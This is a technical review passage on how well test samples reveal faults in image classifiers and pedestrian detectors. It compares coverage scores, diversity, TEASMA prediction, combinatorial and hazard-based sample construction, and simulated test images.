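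This measure does not need 20 training runs per mutant. Each trained copy is a detector the team might have submitted for acceptance, so each can count as a separate case if the analysis accounts for the similarity between copies. If one training run takes a day, 200 mutants would occupy 30 machines for about a week. Briefly training the finished detector on faulty data would take less time, but the resulting faults might differ from those produced by a full training run.

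The pool can also lack the same kinds of cases as the training and test images. If none of them shows a wheelchair user, a mutant that misses every wheelchair user counts as meeting the requirement, and the estimated detection power stays at 75%.

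## Studies of whether coverage scores predict fault detection

To measure detection power with planted faults, a team needs many trained mutants and a large labelled reference pool, but it often has to judge a sample before it has either. Suppose it has recorded a million street images and can afford to label 10,000. It would like a number it can compute for any candidate set of 10,000 before labelling any images and without knowing the detector's faults.

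For ordinary software, statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, so a low score means the tests never ran many of the statements. A trained network has no such statements, so researchers have to measure coverage of something else. Their score is useful only if samples that score higher also reveal more faults.

### Four ways to score a sample

Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. If one image activates neurons A and B in a four-neuron network and another activates B and C, the two images have a coverage of 75%. A few ordinary images are often enough to activate nearly every neuron, so later variants measure each neuron's output in more detail. For k-multisection neuron coverage, the tester divides the range of a neuron's outputs on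 the training data into k sections and counts the sections that the sample's outputs fall into. If the range is 0 to 10, k is 5 and the test images produce outputs of 1, 1.5 and 7, the coverage of that neuron is 2/5. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs beyond either end of the training range, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above it. Top-k neuron coverage counts the neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one image.

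Surprise adequacy, from Jinhan Kim and colleagues, measures how far an input's activations are from those of the training data. The activations in one layer, usually a late one, form a list of numbers called an activation trace. In its simplest form, distance-based surprise is the distance to the nearest training trace. If the training traces are (0, 0) and (3, 0), a test image with the trace (3, 4) has a surprise of 4. Likelihood-based surprise is higher when the trace is less probable given the training traces. To score a sample, the tester divides the range of surprise values into buckets and calculates surprise coverage, the share of buckets that contain at least one test input. With five buckets between 0 and 10, images with surprises of 0.5, 1.2 and 4 fill two buckets, a coverage of 40%. Coverage depends only on the size of each surprise, so if images of a wheelchair user and a pedestrian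 in a snowstorm are equally surprising, including both in a sample gives no higher coverage than including one.

Input distribution coverage, from Dola and colleagues, uses a variational autoencoder instead of the network under test. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to compress each training image into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the image from them. The tester divides the range of each number into intervals and counts how many combinations of intervals the sample includes. Suppose the list has three numbers and each can be low or high. Each of the three pairs of numbers then has four combinations, which makes 12 in total. An image that is low on all three numbers and an image that is high on all three together cover 6 of the 12, while four well-chosen images can cover all of them. Before counting, the method discards images that look unlike the training data.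 If no training image showed a wheelchair, this filter might remove the wheelchair images that the tester most needs.

Geometric diversity measures how much the images in a sample differ from one another. VGG-16, a general-purpose image network, turns each image into a list of features. If $V_S$ is the matrix with one row of features for each image in the sample $S$, then

$$G(S)=\det\!\big(V_S V_S^{\mathsf T}\big)$$

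A sample's diversity is the squared volume of the shape that its images' feature vectors span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image's features are (0.9, 0.1) instead, the two images are nearly alike and the diversity drops to 0.01. The diversity is 0 if the sample contains a duplicate image or has more images than features.

### How to test a score

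A study of any of these scores usually goes as follows:

1. Draw many subsets at random from a labelled test set.
2. Compute the score of each subset.
3. Count the faults that each subset reveals.
4. Correlate the scores with the counts.

Researchers mostly use Spearman's coefficient, which compares the subsets' ranking by score with their ranking by number of faults revealed. It is 1 if the subset with the higher score always reveals more faults, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

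The subsets have to be the same size, because a larger subset usually has higher coverage and triggers more faults. Suppose each image has a 1% chance of activating a given neuron and, independently, a 1% chance of triggering a given fault. On average, 10 images activate about 10% of such neurons and trigger about 10% of such faults. With 100 images, both figures are about 63%, and with 1,000 images they are nearly 100%. A study that mixed the three sizes would find a correlation close to 1 between coverage and faults, even though coverage doesn't help predict faults among subsets of the same size.

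Adversarial inputs can mislead in a similar way. These are images altered slightly, usually using the network's own gradients, so that the network gets them wrong. Suppose a researcher builds four samples of 1,000 images, replacing 0, 100, 200 and 300 of the images with adversarial versions. The number of errors rises by about 100 at each step because the researcher chose images that fail. The alterations also push activations into unusual ranges, so boundary coverage and surprise coverage tend to rise too. The resulting correlation is weak evidence that coverage predicts errors on ordinary photographs, where nobody has arranged for errors and unusual activations to occur together.

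Li and colleagues found in 2019 that high-coverage tests revealed many errors mainly because the generated inputs were adversarial, according to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025). On natural inputs, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the misclassification rate. They argued that adversarial errors occur throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide up, whereas natural errors are sparse, so a sample can cover more of the space without revealing many more natural errors.

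In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues studied how generating tests to raise neuron coverage affects the errors found, the naturalness of the generated images, and how evenly the network's predictions on them are spread over the classes. According to Guo and colleagues, the results suggest that pursuing coverage can damage these other qualities. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, add that higher coverage sometimes coincided with worse fault detection. This is evidence against using neuron coverage to generate images. A team that selects tests from real recordings avoids the risk of unnatural images, but Li and colleagues' finding on natural inputs still applies.

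### Diversity against coverage on natural images

Both early criticisms counted errors. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Zohreh Aghababaeyan and colleagues instead grouped similar errors and treated each group as one fault. They collected every image that a network misclassified in its training and test sets and described each by 512 VGG-16 features, its true class and the class the network had chosen. They then reduced the number of dimensions and applied a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups. A subset revealed a fault if it contained at least one image from that fault's cluster, so a subset with 12 errors from one cluster revealed fewer faults than a subset with 5 errors from five clusters.

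Aghababaeyan and colleagues also checked whether the errors in a cluster share a cause. For each of the ten largest clusters, they retrained the network with 85% of the cluster's images added to the training set and tested it on the other 15%. The network had misclassified all of these images before retraining. Afterwards, it got an average of 67% right for one network and 69% for another. The first network got only 28% right on the remaining clusters. Errors in the same cluster do seem to share a cause, at least in the large clusters. However, the clustering algorithm treats errors in sparse regions as noise, and the researchers deleted these. Their count therefore leaves out any fault that causes only two or three scattered errors, which could easily include a weakness that affects one pedestrian in a thousand.

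The main experiment used six pairings of a network with a dataset. Two networks classified small photographs (CIFAR-10), two classified handwritten digits (MNIST), one classified clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and one classified house numbers (SVHN). For each pairing, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 subsets of natural images at each of five sizes between 100 and 1,000. This gave 30 correlations for every score, one for each pairing and size.

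| Score | Significant positive correlations with faults, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

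Of the 210 correlations for the seven coverage scores, 18 were positive and significant. In a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about five such correlations. Some of the scores may have a slight relationship with fault detection, but not one a team could rely on. One reason may be that random subsets of the same size from the same collection resemble each other, so their coverage hardly varies. These results don't rule out that neuron coverage could detect a severely unbalanced sample, such as one with no night images.

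Geometric diversity did far better, and it needs no access to the network. However, a statistically significant correlation can still be weak. With 60 subsets, a coefficient of about 0.25 is significant, but at that level the more diverse of two subsets would reveal more faults only about 58% of the time. Aghababaeyan and colleagues expected at most a moderate correlation, because clusters only approximate faults.

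Geometric diversity may also have had an advantage in this experiment, because both the diversity score and the fault clusters come from VGG-16 features. A subset that is widely spread in that feature space might cover more clusters for that reason alone. To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered the whole test set for two of the networks, including the images that the network got right. The number of these clusters in a subset had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults, which makes the simplest version of this explanation less likely. Clustering the errors with features from a different network, and checking whether diversity still correlates with the number of faults, would be more convincing.

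The result also depends on counting clusters rather than individual errors. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the misclassification rate and either diversity or coverage. They consider that rate misleading, and they are right for engineers looking for distinct problems. But an acceptance rule such as "at most 20 misses in 1,000" counts individual errors, so a more diverse sample may reveal more kinds of mistake without making the detector any more likely to fail the rule.

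### Predicting the fault detection rate with TEASMA

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, report much better results for some of the same scores. Their method doesn't assume that a given coverage means the same thing for every network. Instead, it learns the relationship between the score and the faults for one network at a time, from that network's training set, where all images have labels:

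1. Run the network on its training set and cluster the errors into faults, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did.
2. Draw subsets of many sizes from the training set, 300 for each size. Compute each subset's score and its fault detection rate, the share of the clusters from which it contains at least one member.
3. Fit a curve, or a regression tree, that predicts the fault detection rate from the score. A regression tree divides the range of scores into segments and predicts the average rate in each.
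4. Compute the score of a new, unlabelled test sample and read off the predicted rate, with a 95% prediction interval.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested four scores on eight network-dataset pairs, with datasets ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs. The scores were distance-based surprise coverage, likelihood-based surprise coverage, input distribution coverage, and a mutation score computed from copies of the network with altered weights. The researchers then compared the predicted fault detection rates with the actual rates on subsets of the test sets.

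| Score | Lowest R² | Slope (actual against predicted) | Average error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.94 | 0.95 to 1.23 | 0.09 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Input distribution coverage | 0.90 | 1.10 to 1.62 | 0.18 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 0.79 | 1.48 to 8.32 | not given |

R² measures how closely the points follow a straight line, but predictions can be inaccurate even when the fit is close. In one of the eight pairings, likelihood-based surprise coverage had an R² of 0.94 and a slope of 8.32, so subsets revealed about eight times as many faults as predicted. Predictions were typically off by about 9 percentage points with the mutation score, and by nearly twice that with distance-based surprise coverage or input distribution coverage. But the mutation score took about five times as long to use as distance-based surprise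 coverage and eight times as long as input distribution coverage.

The fitted curves differ greatly between networks. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to a fault detection rate of about 20% for a network that read house numbers and about 80% for one that classified clothes. For two networks, subsets that revealed nearly all the faults had a distance-based surprise coverage below 40%. A rule such as "the sample must reach 90% coverage" therefore implies different fault detection rates for different networks, and a team that retrains its network has to fit the curve again.

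TEASMA defines faults as clusters of the network's errors on its own training set. This assumes, among other things, that the training and test data have similar distributions, as Abbasishahkoo and colleagues acknowledge. If a detector's training images showed no wheelchair users, no cluster would represent them. TEASMA would then assign an error on a wheelchair user in the test sample to the nearest cluster and count it as finding a different fault.

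When they calculated the actual rates, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also left out clusters that contained no errors from the full test set, so that the varying quality of the test sets wouldn't affect the comparison. The full test set therefore always has a rate of 100%, and the experiment can't show whether that set lacks some kind of input altogether.

A test sample can also have a high fault detection rate without high detection power. Suppose a detector's errors form 15 clusters, and a sample of 1,000 pedestrians contains one error from each. The fault detection rate is 100%, but the detector still passes if the rule allows 20 misses.

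### Why the two sets of results need not conflict

In Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiment, distance-based surprise coverage had no significant positive correlation with faults in any of 30 comparisons. In TEASMA's training-set experiments, the same score had a rank correlation of at least 0.99 with the fault detection rate for all eight pairings. The two studies count faults in nearly the same way, and Lionel Briand is an author of both. The results most likely differ because Aghababaeyan and colleagues kept subset size fixed, while TEASMA varies it until the detection rate runs from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. Larger subsets fill more buckets and contain errors from more clusters.

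One of TEASMA's results supports this explanation. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues calculated the mutation score in three ways. Two tend to give larger subsets a higher score. The better of these two counts the classes in which a sample kills each mutant, and its correlation with the fault detection rate was at least 0.98. The third method averages the share of mutants that each input kills. This average doesn't grow with subset size, and its correlation with the fault detection rate was below 0.1 for every pairing.

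The two studies therefore apply to different decisions. A team choosing between two samples of 10,000 images needs a score that predicts fault detection at a fixed size, and coverage did badly at this. A team deciding whether 2,000 images are enough, or whether to label another 5,000, needs a prediction across sizes, which TEASMA provides. But the number of images might predict the fault detection rate almost as well as the score does. TEASMA's research questions compare the four scores with each other, not with a prediction from size alone, so they don't show how much the scores add.

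A coverage score is most likely to add information beyond sample size when the sample contains a lot of repetition. A good score would be lower for 10,000 video frames from a few clips than for 10,000 images from separate streets. Both studies drew random subsets from collections of mostly separate images, so neither tested this case.

### The evidence by 2026

Guo and colleagues found 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing, published between 2019 and 2025. They concluded overall that more coverage of a network's internal structure doesn't necessarily improve error detection, and that such coverage correlates only weakly with robustness and fairness. Surprise coverage performs somewhat better than neuron coverage. In a 2024 study, Yan and colleagues kept sample size fixed and varied the share of adversarial inputs. Surprise coverage rose with that share, while scores based on neuron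 outputs did not reliably do so. This result doesn't contradict the poor results of surprise coverage on natural images, because the errors were adversarial. Also in 2024, Wang and colleagues found surprise coverage a better indicator of natural errors than neuron-based scores.

The studies also disagree about using the scores to decide which images to label first. Weiss and colleagues (2022) found that DeepGini, which measures how unsure the network is about its answer, worked better overall than coverage. Ma and colleagues (2021) had reached a similar conclusion about uncertainty measures. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, distance-based surprise coverage performed better than both the uncertainty measures and neuron coverage.

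One response to the criticism was to design a better score. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, which measures how the outputs of the neurons in each layer vary together. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, where $\varsigma_{ij}$ is the covariance between the outputs of neurons $i$ and $j$, the score is

$$NLC_l=\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|\varsigma_{ij}|$$

The total score is the sum over all layers. Yuan and colleagues reported that this score outperformed the existing ones. Kim and colleagues dispute this in their 2026 review, though its lead author, Jinhan Kim, also introduced a rival score, surprise adequacy.

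Their main objection is that adding test inputs can lower the score. For example, if two inputs produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a single neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the score falls even though no input was removed. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any input that would lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the inputs. If +5 and −5 come first, the final score is 62.5, and if +10 and −10 come first, it is 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.4% below it on ImageNet. The score also has no upper limit, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop adding images. In all their experiments, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total score.

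The review also questions how Yuan and colleagues tested the score. They expected an effective score to be higher for 10,000 original images than for 1,000 images with small adversarial changes that left every prediction the same. Only Neural Coverage met this expectation. Kim and colleagues reply that such altered images can be useful tests because they lie closer to the point where the network changes its prediction. To check, they planted faults with DeepCrime. The original CIFAR-10 test set killed 44 of 101 mutants, and the altered images killed 46. This result undermines the assumption that the altered images must be worse tests, though a difference of two mutants doesn't show that they are better.

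In another comparison, Yuan and colleagues assumed that 10,000 real images are more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images. Kim and colleagues object that this depends on how diversity is measured. They found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images produced nearly the same histograms of neuron activity as the full test set. The objection is fair, but the result also shows a weakness of measuring diversity by neuron activity. Noisy copies of pictures of 100 random pedestrians, for example, will probably include no wheelchair users.

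### Using the scores in practice

Many engineers have trouble computing these scores. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews by You and colleagues in which practitioners complained of inconsistent workflows, techniques without public code, and poor integration with their other tools. Some of the available code depends on broken software packages. The scores also need different preparation. K-multisection coverage requires recording every neuron's range on the training data, and input distribution coverage requires training an autoencoder.

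ADEPT is a tool that uses one set of commands to compute most of the scores described here, as well as mutation scores and a measure of how well a sample covers the network's decision boundaries. It stores intermediate results for reuse and reports each score with its important settings, such as the layer and the number of mutants, which can change the score. It accepts only models built with the Keras library. Kao and colleagues present ADEPT as a piece of engineering and report no experiment on whether the scores predict faults.

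The experiments by Aghababaeyan and colleagues and by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues all used classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A pedestrian detector has to find people within an image, and a person in a wheelchair may take up less than 1% of a street scene. Features of the whole image will mostly describe buildings, road and sky, so a sample could have high geometric diversity because it comes from 50 cities and still contain no wheelchair users. A team could instead compute the score on cut-out images of pedestrians, but it would first have to find the pedestrians, and if it used the detector to do so, it would leave out the people the detector misses.

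Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage scores by how they change across samples that differ in their ability to reveal real or planted faults. A team with requirement-violating mutants and a labelled reference pool could do this for its own detector. It could draw 100 samples of 1,000 pedestrians each from the pool, some at random and some with more people from rare subgroups, and compute each sample's coverage score. It would then apply the acceptance rule to every mutant on every sample and check whether the rule rejects more mutants on samples with higher scores. Each mutant needs to process the pool only once, because the team can reuse the outputs for all 100 samples.

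## Samples built from lists of conditions and hazards

Engineers can list the things that might make the function err, such as fog, low sun or a wheelchair, and make sure the sample contains each of them. A team can use this list to see what its sample lacks, which it can't learn from coverage scores based on neurons or image features. The list helps most with rare combinations. If 1% of pedestrians are in fog and 0.1% use a wheelchair, and the two are independent, a random sample of 10,000 pedestrians has only a 9.5% chance of including a wheelchair user in fog. If the list includes this combination, a sample built from it is certain to contain one.

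The engineers can build the list from the conditions in the operating domain, an analysis of how cameras and vision algorithms go wrong, or classes of defect they already know about.

### Counting combinations of conditions

Suppose a team describes its operating domain by ten conditions, such as weather, time of day and clothing, and gives each condition four possible values. There are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, full combinations, far more than anyone could photograph. But there are only

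$$\binom{10}{2}\times 4^2 = 45\times 16 = 720$$

pairs of values, such as fog with dark clothing. An image has one value for each condition, so it covers 45 pairs at once. Covering all 720 takes at least 16 images, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough. Testers of ordinary software use the same saving and call it combinatorial testing.

In 2018, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka introduced k-projection coverage for test images, which measures the share of all possible combinations of $k$ values that appear in at least one image. With $k=2$, a sample that contains 684 of the 720 pairs has 95% coverage. The team has to remove combinations that hardly ever occur from the list by hand. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, give the example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow.

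A sample can cover every pair and still miss a fault that needs three conditions at once. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians who wear dark clothes on a rainy night, but has no trouble when only two of these conditions are present. These four images cover every pair of values:

| Time | Weather | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | Light |
| Day | Rain | Dark |
| Night | Dry | Dark |
| Night | Rain | Light |

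None of them triggers the fault. Ten conditions with four values each give 7,680 combinations of three values, and one image covers 120 of them. Thirty images that cover every pair of values therefore cover at most 3,600 of these combinations, or 47%.

One image per pair of conditions also gives little power to detect a fault. If a detector misses 30% of pedestrians under some pair of conditions, a single image has a 70% chance of not showing the problem, and a single miss would rarely change the verdict. A larger sample helps with both difficulties. Suppose the team assembles 3,200 images with one pedestrian each and picks the value of every condition at random, with equal probability. Each pair then occurs in about 200 images and each triple in about 50. The acceptance rule allows at most 10 misses for any pair.

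If the detector misses 80% of pedestrians when all three conditions hold and 1% otherwise, it will miss about 41 of the 200 people photographed on rainy nights and fail by a wide margin. A detector that misses 1% of people everywhere has less than a 1% chance of exceeding the allowance for any of the 720 pairs. But a fault that appears only when five conditions hold at once would affect only about 3 of the 200 images for each pair, so this sample usually wouldn't reveal it.

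The coverage figure also depends on how complete the list is. Suppose the team covers all 720 pairs and then realises that it left out fog. Adding fog as a fifth kind of weather creates 36 new pairs, so coverage drops only from 100% to 95%, even though the sample contains no fog.

### Performance in each situation

A list of conditions also lets a team calculate a separate miss rate for each situation, as Herd and colleagues do with CUBICS. They tested the object detector YOLOv12 on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K. The table gives some of their counts for people.

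| Situation | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

The 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk have almost no effect on the overall figure. The detector's recall for them was 23%, which does not look adequate, although Herd and colleagues describe this situation as one where recall looks adequate but more data are needed. More data would help, but a detector that found 65% of people in such fog would find 5 or fewer out of 22 in less than one in 10,000 tests. That calculation assumes 22 independent encounters, but some of these people may have been standing together in the same image.

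The method also depends on correct labels for the weather and the time of day. Herd and colleagues deliberately relabelled some clear-day results as fog and found that even a few made the fog estimate visibly more optimistic. By the counts in the table, relabelling 22 of the clear-day pedestrians (about 0.5%) would raise the share of pedestrians detected in fog from 23% to about 44%.

Some situations have hardly any test data. For example, the test set contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A simple count gives a recall of 0%. CUBICS starts from an assumed recall of 50%, which this one observation lowers only to 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67. The high uncertainty is more useful to the team than either percentage because it indicates where to collect images next.

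CUBICS treats each full combination of conditions as a separate situation, so the data it needs grows very quickly with the number of conditions. With ten conditions of four values each, reducing the uncertainty to 0.01 in every situation would take 198 observations in each of 1,048,576 situations, or about 208 million in total. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this growth and suggest models that share information between related situations. They also warn that the overall estimate can't account for conditions nobody has listed.

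### A hazard analysis for computer vision

People asked to name difficult conditions tend to name the obvious ones, such as rain and darkness. Chemical engineers use a more systematic procedure, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They divide a plant into parts, list the properties of each part, and combine each property with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". For each combination, they ask what could go wrong.

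Oliver Zendel and colleagues applied this procedure to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). They followed light from its source through the air and off objects into the lens, the sensor and the algorithm. This gave seven places where information could be lost, with 52 properties in total. They then combined each property with 17 guide words. For instance, "intensity of the light source" and "more" led to overexposed objects, while "reflectance" and "close" led to a mirrored scene that an algorithm might take for a real one. Discussing all 884 combinations took a year and produced 947 entries.

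Six experts tried out the list on stereo vision, which calculates distances from two camera images. They judged 289 of the entries relevant and looked for them in three public datasets. They found 34 (12%) in the 2006 version of Middlebury, a set of indoor scenes, 57 (20%) in the 2014 version, and 76 (26%) in KITTI's street scenes. The hazards they found mostly involved too much light, too little light, plain surfaces and hidden objects. Many effects of multiple light sources, the air and the sensor were missing from all three datasets.

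The experts also outlined the hazards in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. Error rates inside the outlines were 1.05 to 2.23 times those for all images as a whole. Boxes of the same size in random positions had roughly average error rates, so the small size of the outlined areas doesn't explain the difference. The listed hazards seem to make images harder, at least for these algorithms.

KITTI's correct distances come from a laser scanner, which also has trouble with reflections, transparent objects and very dark surfaces. Only 46% of all pixels, and 37% of those inside the outlined hazards, had a correct distance to compare with. A test on a dataset that contains a hazard can therefore miss many of the errors the hazard causes.

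### Hazards missing from public datasets

In a larger study, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) rewrote the general entries as 117 specific ones for stereo vision. One entry requires fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance, and another requires a very dark object with no visible texture. At least two people then searched each of five dataset families for one good example of every entry. Each example had to fill a reasonable part of the image and have correct distances for comparison.

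They found 48 of the 117 hazards in at least one of the five, and 50 in none. The other 19 apparently occurred only in examples that were too small, lacked correct distances or divided the experts. The missing hazards included dried mud on one lens, a cracked lens, a cloud of pollen or leaves, and one of the two cameras being out of focus, all of which could happen to a car.

No dataset family contained more of the hazards than Sintel, which had 16 in 1,064 frames from an animated film. The Middlebury collections had 14 in about 60 image pairs. A larger dataset doesn't necessarily contain more kinds of hazard, particularly if its images come from the same few scenes.

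Zendel and colleagues also ran a range of stereo algorithms on these datasets. Frames with a listed hazard were over-represented among those where an algorithm got more than 20% of the pixels wrong. Using 13 hazard frames from Sintel, they could compare the algorithms about as well as with a random selection of the same size. This is useful for ranking algorithms, but an acceptance test has to compare one function with a limit, and 13 frames are too few for that. Zendel and colleagues also say that representative statistics need more than one example per hazard.

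*WildDash* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2018) used the hazard list to build a new test set for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. It selected frames from dashcam videos shot around the world and grouped the hazards into ten clusters, including blur, particles in the air and dirt on the windscreen. Each frame is rated none, low or high for each cluster, so users can compare a network's scores at the three levels. The benchmark has 141 ordinary frames and 15 that a network should recognise as unusable, such as an upside-down street or an aquarium.

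The clusters combine hazards because there weren't enough real images to test each hazard separately. Even so, if the 141 frames were split evenly between the three severities of a cluster, there would be only 47 in each. One frame can also contain several hazards. If most of the rainy frames are also dark, darkness may be the cause of a low score for rain.

A hazard analysis that traces light to the sensor is also unlikely to reveal every fault caused by training data. For example, a detector can miss a wheelchair user in good light because its training images included too few similar people, even though no information was lost on the way to the sensor. An analyst might think of wheelchairs in response to the guide word "other than", and the 2018 clusters include uncommon versions of familiar objects, but the procedure has no step that compares the list of hazards with the training images.

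### Known classes of defect

Software testers know that programs sometimes divide by zero or read past the end of an array, so they write tests for these mistakes. Sahu and Carlan apply this approach, called defect-based testing, to learned functions. By their definition, a good test dataset contains problematic inputs that can uncover defects. An adequate one uncovers defects from every class that the safety engineers have identified as critical. Their process has four steps:

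1. Choose a measure of the test data, or a method for extending it, and identify the class of defect it addresses.
2. Apply it. If the result is below target, add new inputs.
3. Run the function on the new inputs and measure its performance. A worse score counts as a sign that the inputs are effective, and a threshold can filter out the rest.
4. If needed, choose another measure and repeat the steps.

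Sahu and Carlan tried this on two tasks with the Neural Network Dependability Kit, an open-source set of tools. One function recognised stop signs in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes of sign. The images had no label for snow, so Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to them. They also generated images that produced combinations of neuron activity missing from the test set.

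The other function marked the railway track and other objects in images from RailSem19, a set of 8,500 views from the front of trains and trams. Sahu and Carlan trained it on 4,200 of these images and tested it on 1,000. The test images covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%. But the weather was only sunny, rainy or cloudy, so Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog. They also added random noise to imitate a poor sensor.

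The score for this task is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of correctly marked pixels by the number that the function, the annotators or both assigned to that class, then averages the results over the classes.

| Task and change | Original images | Changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, snow | 3.33% missed | 32.6% missed |
| Stop signs, missing neuron patterns | 3.33% missed | 98.33% missed |
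| Railway, fog | mIoU 57.68% | mIoU 43.87% |
| Railway, sensor noise | mIoU 57.89% | mIoU about 5% |

In a further test, they altered images of other signs to make the function mistake them for stop signs, and this worked for 25.82% of the images.

### What a lower score can show

Sahu and Carlan conclude that the enhanced datasets contain critical inputs that uncover the functions' weaknesses. The snow result supports part of this conclusion. If the artificial snow is realistic, the function has a weakness in snow that the original sample couldn't have revealed. The new sample contains inputs that trigger that weakness, which is the first condition for detecting it.

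But the lower score doesn't show that the weakness would make the function miss a requirement. Sahu and Carlan give no numerical limit for misses in snow or overall. If the overall limit were 5% and snow affected 1% of encounters, the function would miss 3.6% of stop signs in use and meet its requirement. Snow would have to affect about 5.7% of encounters for the function to exceed the limit. If there were a separate 5% limit for snow, the function would far exceed it.

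Adding a few hard inputs to a sample may not change whether the function passes, just as a few wheelchair users in a random sample don't. For example, if a sample of 1,000 stop signs includes 10 in snow, the function will miss about 3 of those 10 and about 33 of the other 990.

A harder sample can be worse at distinguishing sound functions from faulty ones. Suppose function A misses 3% of signs in real snow and function B misses 15%, with a limit of 5%. On images with moderate artificial snow, A misses 4% and B 20%, so the test correctly passes A and fails B. On images with very heavy snow, A misses 90% and B 95%. The heavy snow raises the miss rates far more, but both functions fail, so the test no longer separates them. The 98.33% miss rate may be an example of this, because images generated to produce unusual neuron activity don't have to resemble anything a camera would record, and an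 acceptable function might fail on them too.

The filter in the third step creates another problem because it favours inputs that the current function gets wrong. Suppose a team adds images of 200 wheelchair users and its detector finds nearly all of them. The score hardly changes, so the filter might remove these images. If the next version of the detector can no longer detect wheelchair users, the sample can't reveal it. The images are therefore worth keeping if the team will use the sample for acceptance tests of many versions.

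Mani, Sankaran and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, also report a large drop in accuracy. They check whether a classifier's test set has equal numbers of inputs from each class and enough inputs near the boundary between each pair of classes. On test sets that met their criteria, the accuracy of some image classifiers fell by more than 70%. However, they count an input as near the boundary if the classifier's confidence falls in a set range that they treat as weak classification. Choosing inputs that a classifier is unsure about will usually lower its accuracy, even if it has no serious fault.

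A better check would run the acceptance test on mutants trained with and without snowy images, to see whether enlarging the sample makes the test reject more of the faulty mutants without rejecting many more of the sound ones.

A function may also meet its requirement only with help from the rest of the system. Sahu and Carlan added a monitor that rejects images with unfamiliar neuron activity. Among the snowy images it let through, the miss rate was 7.9% instead of 32.6%. A monitor that rejected nearly every snowy image could also achieve a low miss rate on the rest, so to judge this improvement, a team would need to know how many images the monitor rejected and what the vehicle does after a rejection.

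### Simulated and altered images

Few teams can photograph pedestrians in every pair of 40 listed conditions, let alone find 200 examples of each pair. A simulator can generate these images on demand and record exactly where every pedestrian is, so no labels are missing. Two of the three datasets with the most hazards in the 2017 study, Sintel and Freiburg, consist of computer-generated images.

Altering real photographs takes even fewer resources. Sahu and Carlan chose this approach because they lacked the resources to collect new images, and they leave open whether altered images can replace real ones in a test. Testers can also compare each altered image with its original. If the function finds a sign in the original but misses it after snow is added, the alteration caused the miss.

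The cause may be the way the software draws the snow, though. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, as the hazard list of Zendel and colleagues specifies, whereas a uniform grey layer dims everything equally. A network might fail on the grey layer but cope with real fog, or cope with the layer but fail in real fog, where headlights glow and the road is wet. In snow, people also dress differently and may walk in the road to avoid an icy pavement, which summer photographs with added snow don't show.

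Altered images don't add new people or places either. A thousand photographs with fog added still show the same thousand scenes.

To find out whether a simulated test can replace a real one, a team can compare which versions of a detector each test rejects. Suppose the team tests 40 versions on several hundred real pedestrians in fog, and 20 versions exceed the limit for fog. The simulated test rejects 16 of these 20, and 6 of the 20 that meet the limit. Measured against the results on real images, the simulated test has a detection power of 80% for these faults and a false-rejection rate of 30%. Comparing only the average miss rates on real and simulated images could miss this disagreement, because the averages could be identical even if the two tests rejected different versions.

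This comparison requires real images of fog, which the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary. But a few hundred may be enough to check the simulated fog, and the team can then use the simulator for combinations that it can't photograph in sufficient numbers, such as wheelchair users in fog at night. The measured agreement might not hold for these combinations, because a simulator that renders fog accurately may still render wheelchairs poorly.

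## Searches for failures that the test sample missed

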